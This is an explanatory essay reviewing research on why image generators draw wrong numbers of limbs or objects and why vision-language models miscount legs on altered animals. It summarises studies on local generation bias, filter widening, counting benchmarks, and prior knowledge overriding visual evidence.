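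*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on rules they can follow only by using the whole image. In one experiment, every training image showed a row of brackets with an even number of opening brackets and an even number of closing ones. The researchers trained a U-Net with attention, which let distant brackets affect each other.

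The model soon drew clear brackets. With 16 in a row, however, about half its images broke the rule throughout training, the same share as if it had chosen each bracket at random. With eight in a row, it eventually reproduced many of its training images but still broke the rule 25% of the time.

In another experiment, each training image contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 combinations of four digits, 670 obey this rule, so random digits would obey it 6.7% of the time. The researchers trained the models on 470 of the valid combinations. A U-Net eventually obeyed the rule in 20.6% of its images, and a diffusion transformer in about 90%. But fewer than 0.5% of either model's images showed a valid combination missing from the training set, so the transformer had mostly memorised combinations rather than learned to add.

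To measure how locally the models worked, Lu and colleagues calculated how much the output for the top-left digit changed when each input pixel changed. They squared these sensitivities and calculated what share of the total came from the digit's own quarter of the picture. In the U-Net, this share stayed above 75% throughout training. In the transformer, it started high and then dropped as the images began to satisfy the rule.

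The paper attributes this to how training works rather than to the design of the network. In the row of brackets, knowing one bracket gives no information about any other single bracket, and you need the whole row to tell whether the number is even. The paper proves that training a simple two-layer network on such a rule first teaches it to treat each symbol separately, and that learning anything else is then hard.

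Legs are an easier case because they are not independent. Seeing a dog's front leg makes a second one nearby more likely. But the bias can appear without complete independence. Models trained on 1,000 common English words or 1,000 Chinese characters also went through a stage of combining well-formed pieces into nonsense. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, two large text-to-image models, worked mostly locally when they drew text.

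More varied training pictures may help by making memorisation impractical. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) predicts that diffusion models trained on limited data will produce images that are coherent locally but not as a whole. This fits the recovery in accuracy that Jeong and colleagues saw with their largest set of sphere images.

### Correcting the number by widening the filters

The most direct evidence that region size affects the number of objects is that Stable Diffusion models trained on pictures 512 pixels wide repeat objects when people use them to make pictures 1,024 pixels wide. He, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed in *ScaleCrafter* that each copy looked reasonable and only the number was wrong. They suspected that part of the network was covering too small a share of the larger picture.

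The researchers tested attention and convolution separately, without retraining the model. Restoring the range that attention had during training made almost no difference. They then widened the convolutional filters by leaving gaps between the weights, so that a filter three positions wide covered five. This corrected the number of objects but also produced noisy backgrounds and repeated edges.

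To reduce these faults, they used the widest filters in the deeper layers and the noisier steps. *FreeScale* went further and restored the original filters for the last few steps. The correction evidently happens mostly before the final details form, which is another reason to doubt that extra objects appear only at the end. According to *InfoScale* (2025), later methods also commonly use widened filters, but lose some detail as a result.

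Limb errors also become more common at higher resolutions. *One Small Step in Latent, One Giant Leap for Pixels* (2025) used a GPT-based model to inspect pictures that SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, made at increasing resolutions. The model found merged limbs in none of 100 pictures at the lowest resolution and in 11 at the highest. Other errors, including wrong numbers of limbs, also increased overall.

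These experiments changed only the network's reach or the size of the picture, so they are good evidence that a region too small for the picture can cause repetition. They are weaker evidence about pictures of normal size, where the filters have the same reach as in training and an extra leg may have another cause.

### How this differs from smoothness and from adding up parts

Locality and smoothness make a network deviate from the ideal score in different ways. A smooth network can't change its output sharply enough between correct images, whereas a local one lacks information from the rest of the picture. The output of Kamb and Ganguli's formula can change as sharply as necessary when the noise is low, yet it still includes three-legged trousers, so smoothness isn't needed for such errors. Aithal and colleagues' model produced wrong values after training on single numbers, which have no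 separate regions, so locality can't explain those errors. Either cause could contribute to the wrong finger counts that Fu and colleagues measured.

Sobieski and colleagues, who attribute such errors to false degrees of freedom, also slightly altered the starting noise for 128 generated hands and ran the model again. Hands with errors tended to change more than correct ones. This would fit a model in which the evidence for drawing a finger only narrowly outweighed the evidence against it in separate regions, but it would also fit a model that had learned that the number of fingers can vary.

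A diffusion model draws an extra leg because the pixels in one region look like the beginning of a leg, and no information from the rest of the picture makes a leg there less likely. Activation maximisation can produce very similar pictures, but it draws a second head because that adds to the total evidence for the animal, which a diffusion model does not try to maximise.

The two causes should also produce different mistakes. Adding up evidence favours more parts, never fewer. Separate local choices can produce too many or too few, and Kamb and Ganguli's networks drew trousers with both errors. The remedies differ too, since wider filters corrected the number of objects in Stable Diffusion, but a classifier with wide receptive fields still adds up the evidence for two heads.

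## Do current systems draw and count limbs correctly?

The diffusion models that drew three-legged trousers and hands with the wrong number of fingers were mostly small ones that researchers had trained for experiments. Commercial systems are far larger and learn from text as well as pictures, and many can answer questions about a picture. For these systems, counting limbs can mean drawing an animal with its normal number of limbs, drawing the number the user asks for, or counting the limbs in a given picture. A system can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

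### Drawing the normal number

In early 2025, generators still often got limbs wrong. For *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*, Asperti, George and colleagues (2025) had twelve generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1, imitate paintings from the past five centuries. Most of the generators had trouble with hands and fingers, and animals frequently had an unnatural number of legs or heads. The researchers gave no error rate. They thought hands were difficult because hands often hold things or overlap other parts of the body. A walking dog's legs also overlap, so the same explanation could apply to them.

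Image generators still made these errors in 2026. *ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of generators on realistic tasks, lists distorted human figures among the recurring mistakes and treats visible flaws as an open problem even for the strongest models. In *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a collection of generated pictures with obvious flaws, the flaws in Midjourney's pictures were most often in hands and limbs. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which introduces a new image generator, includes a checklist for judging pictures that requires exactly five fingers on each visible hand, and two arms and two legs on each body. The need for these checks suggests that generators still sometimes get the counts wrong.

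It is harder to tell how common the errors are. *SalArt-VQA* uses pictures chosen because they were flawed, so it can't show how often Midjourney makes such mistakes. Studies also define the errors differently, even in pictures of people. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares several collections of labelled pictures and notes that one labels some hands as missing that others would label as deformed. Animals have been studied less than people, although *SalArt-VQA* covers extra or missing tails, wings, trunks, paws and hooves.

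Training can reduce the errors. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) used pairs of pictures, one with a deliberate anatomical defect, to train a generator to favour the picture without it. This substantially lowered the share of faulty pictures on new prompts. The method resembles the earlier experiment in which Sinha and colleagues showed a GAN examples of wrong counts. However, Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model, judged which pictures were faulty. Such models often overlook extra limbs, so the true error rates may be higher.

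### Drawing a number on request

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 generators on prompts for 1 to 15 objects, such as 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolour style. Five graduate students checked the results. The generators succeeded on roughly 60% to 80% of the prompts for one to five objects and 10% to 30% of those for six to ten. For 11 to 15 objects, most succeeded less than 10% of the time. Google's Imagen 3 did best, with an average of 43%. Splitting a large number into smaller groups in the prompt generally didn't help.

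The scoring was generous, because each generator made four pictures per prompt and passed if any one of them had the right number. Imagen 3's accuracy for single pictures could have been as low as 11%, if it never got more than one of the four right.

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on counts of up to 100 objects, whereas an earlier test by Kajić and colleagues (2024) stopped at about ten. Its 640,000 prompts cover 1,600 kinds of object. Half of the prompts ask for one kind and half for two, and some also specify a layout (a grid, a natural scene or a random arrangement). The researchers ran all the prompts on two open generators and on two methods designed to improve counting or object placement. They ran a sample of 3,200 prompts on five commercial systems.

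Three object detectors estimated how many objects each picture contained. For each kind of object in the prompt, the researchers divided the size of the error by the number requested:

$$e=\frac{|\text{estimated}-\text{requested}|}{\text{requested}}.$$

The score is 1 minus the average of these errors, or 0 if that would be negative.

A picture with four objects instead of five can score 0.8, so the scores are not percentages of correct pictures. A correct picture can also lose points, because the researchers add up the detectors' confidence in each object instead of counting every object as 1. If the detectors find all five objects with a confidence of 0.8 each, the estimate is 4 and the score is 0.8. Half of the prompts also ask for defects such as blurred, merged or cropped objects, which make counting harder.

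The table gives the average scores for prompts with one kind of object.

| System | 1–25 objects | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (open generator) | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (open generator) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Bounded Attention (controls where objects go) | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| CountGen (designed for counting) | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

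The commercial systems showed the same decline. The best scored below 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. These results are partly out of date, since the OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025. The scores above 50 objects are less reliable, because people often disagreed about how many objects those pictures showed. Even for fewer than ten objects, no system scored above 0.67 on a set of 243 more natural prompts.

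Layout made a considerable difference. Prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.32 for random arrangements and 0.31 for natural scenes. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that objects compete for space. Suppose a picture has room for $M$ separate objects, the generator places $n$ objects at random, and any that land in the same place merge into one. The expected number lost is

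$$n-M\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n\right].$$

With 100 places, a request for 50 objects loses about 10 on average because some share a place, but a request for four loses only 0.06. A grid prevents these losses by giving each object its own place. The researchers note that grids could also help in other ways, such as making the objects larger or the background simpler.

Crowding doesn't explain wrong numbers of legs well, because an animal has few legs to place and merging can't produce an extra one. A more relevant error in *NumBench* is a correct total with the wrong number of each animal. If a prompt asks for three cats and two dogs, a picture of five cats scores only 1/6. Similarly, two dogs can have eight legs in total, but with five on one dog and three on the other. *NumBench* tests counts of whole objects, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

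### Asking for an unusual number of legs

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini to edit pictures of ordinary animals so that each had a specific, unusual number of legs, from one to five. They used these pictures to test how well other models count. Two people first counted the legs in each picture without knowing the intended number. The researchers kept a picture only if both people gave that number and found the picture clear and realistic.

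Only 110 of the 302 edited pictures (36%) passed. When the researchers asked for an animal in an unusual colour or a traffic sign in an unusual shape, about 90% passed. Only 38% passed when Gemini had to put two objects in an unusual position relative to each other, so number was not the only difficulty. Some animal pictures also failed because the legs were unclear or the editing was visible, so 36% understates how often Gemini drew the requested number. Still, Wang and colleagues consider the results consistent with a tendency to draw familiar arrangements.

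*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar tendency in an older version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five in its logo. The researchers did get usable pictures with an extra leg for 91 of 100 kinds of animal, but they needed only one good picture of each.

Generators can thus draw an extra finger nobody asked for, yet fail to draw an extra leg on request. Both errors are possible because a generator that has learned to draw four legs may occasionally draw five by mistake, but a request for five has to override what it has learned.

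### Counting the legs in a picture

Vo and colleagues used their altered pictures to test whether vision-language models could count the legs. The 91 animals were 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They showed the models each picture at three sizes and used two prompts, "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

The five main models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) averaged 2.1% accuracy when counting the legs of altered animals. They answered every question correctly about a sample of unaltered pictures, which included animals. When they miscounted the legs of altered animals, they gave the animal's usual number 94% of the time. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, so the alterations were easy to see.

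| Model | Correct leg counts, altered animals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% |
| o3 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D (trained to point) | 46% |
| Molmo-72B (trained to point) | 49% |
| Moondream-2B (trained to point) | 74% |

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge raised accuracy by only about two percentage points across all the study's pictures, which included logos and flags as well as animals. Asking the models to locate the items before counting did not help significantly either.

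The exceptions were models that had learned to point at objects by giving their coordinates. A model that has to find each leg can't get the answer just by recognising the animal. Moondream-2B is tiny by current standards, but its counting tool lists a position for every leg and gives the length of the list as the answer. Pointing was optional for the two Molmo models, which counted the legs correctly 83% and 90% of the time when they did point. They may have pointed more often in easier pictures, but Moondream pointed in every picture and still far outperformed the larger general-purpose models.

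### Where the fifth leg gets lost

A vision-language model usually has two main parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to write an answer. An error in either part could make the model miss the fifth leg.

Vo and colleagues investigated where a small model called LLaVA-OneVision-S goes wrong when it counts legs. They trained a simple classifier on the responses of its vision encoder, SigLIP, to distinguish mammals with four legs from mammals with five. The classifier was right 95% of the time on new pictures. The complete model was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model was still right 89% of the time. Vo and colleagues concluded that the encoder detects the extra leg but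 the language model's prior knowledge overrides it.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Gemini made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so the readout may have relied partly on traces of the editing. The complete model also counted poorly in general. It distinguished four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, although there is no usual number of rectangles to bias its answer.

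Probability theory shows how a strong expectation can outweigh visible evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an animal has five legs rather than four are

$$\frac{P(5\mid\text{picture})}{P(4\mid\text{picture})}=\frac{P(\text{picture}\mid 5)}{P(\text{picture}\mid 4)}\times\frac{P(5)}{P(4)}.$$

Suppose the picture is 50 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four, but only one dog in 100,000 has five. The odds that this dog has five legs are then about 1 to 2,000, so "four" is the better answer. That answer is sensible for ordinary photographs, because an apparent fifth leg is usually a tail or part of another dog. But if half the dogs in a test have five legs, the same evidence gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of five.

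Wang and colleagues first showed the models 16 worked examples, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. The examples included normal and altered animals, so the models could expect either. Accuracy on new altered animals rose by 33 and 29 percentage points for two large versions of Qwen3-VL. The examples did not change the models' weights, so the models must already have been able to extract much of the information they needed from the picture.

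However, accuracy on normal animals fell by 6 to 7 points. The models may have learned from the examples partly to treat unusual numbers as more likely, as in the calculation with the dogs. But that alone wouldn't enable a model to distinguish between animals with one, three or five legs.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the picture that the model associated with the animal's name, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them while it answered. The accuracy of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, rose from 41% to 59% on a mixture of normal and altered animals. Blocking the same number of other parts, chosen at random, helped less. This is good evidence that recognising the animal contributes to the wrong answer.

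Vo and colleagues had less success when they showed the models one normal and one altered animal as examples. Accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25% for GPT-4.1 but only from 0.2% to 1.8% for o4-mini. Some of o4-mini's replies included doubts about whether the example labels were correct. Adding a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs raised accuracy to 61% for GPT-4.1 and 8% for o4-mini. With the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number much less often, but it still miscounted.

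Expectations are only part of the problem. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the examples helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs, and didn't reliably improve the counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number.

### How newer models do

Researchers have continued to test newer models with altered pictures. *CDH-Bench* (2026) pairs normal pictures with altered ones, such as a person with five fingers on each hand and the same scene with a sixth finger on one hand. *HoloCount* (2026) includes 163 questions about things with abnormal numbers of parts, such as a three-legged cat or a lobster with one claw. Deng, Qiao and Wan changed the usual number, typically by one to three, and had Gemini generate a picture. They checked the pictures by hand and kept only those in which the number was unambiguous.

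Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.6% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 69.9%, the best results among more than 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The open model Kimi K2.6 got 48.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 35.0%. Kimi K2.6 counted ordinary objects in photographs correctly 89.0% of the time, so its difficulty was not with counting in general.

The rise from about 2% in 2025 to 74% in 2026 exaggerates the progress, because the newer test is easier. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that was tested on both, counted none of Vo and colleagues' altered legs correctly but answered 36.8% of the questions in *HoloCount* correctly. A cat that is missing a leg, or an animal with three extra ones, may be easier to notice than a mammal with one extra leg. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored twice as high as Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the same questions, so some of the progress is real.

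Deng and colleagues suggest that Gemini's design gives more weight to what is in the picture, but didn't test this explanation. The Gemini models may also have had an advantage because Gemini generated the pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than any other model when asked about something absent from the picture, correctly answering "zero" only 55.2% of the time.

### Why this doesn't test the older classifiers

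The optimised pictures and the vision-language models fail in opposite ways. Activation maximisation added extra ostrich heads. A vision-language model can be so biased towards four legs that it answers "four" when an animal plainly has five.

These results don't show that the older convolutional classifiers had also learned the usual number of legs. A language model can learn from text that dogs have four legs, whereas an ImageNet classifier learned only from photographs and category names. The classifier also only has to name the animal, not report how many legs it has. The vision-language models named the animals well and failed only when they had to report the number.

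A readout from SigLIP can distinguish five legs from four, but we can't assume that older classifiers such as GoogLeNet and AlexNet detect a fifth leg, because they differ from SigLIP in both design and training. SigLIP learned from pictures with text, and it did far better on the visual anagrams than a transformer of the same size trained on category labels.

If researchers train such a readout on the older classifiers, they should also pass the normal pictures through the image generator, as Wang and colleagues did, so that traces of editing don't distinguish the altered pictures from the normal ones.
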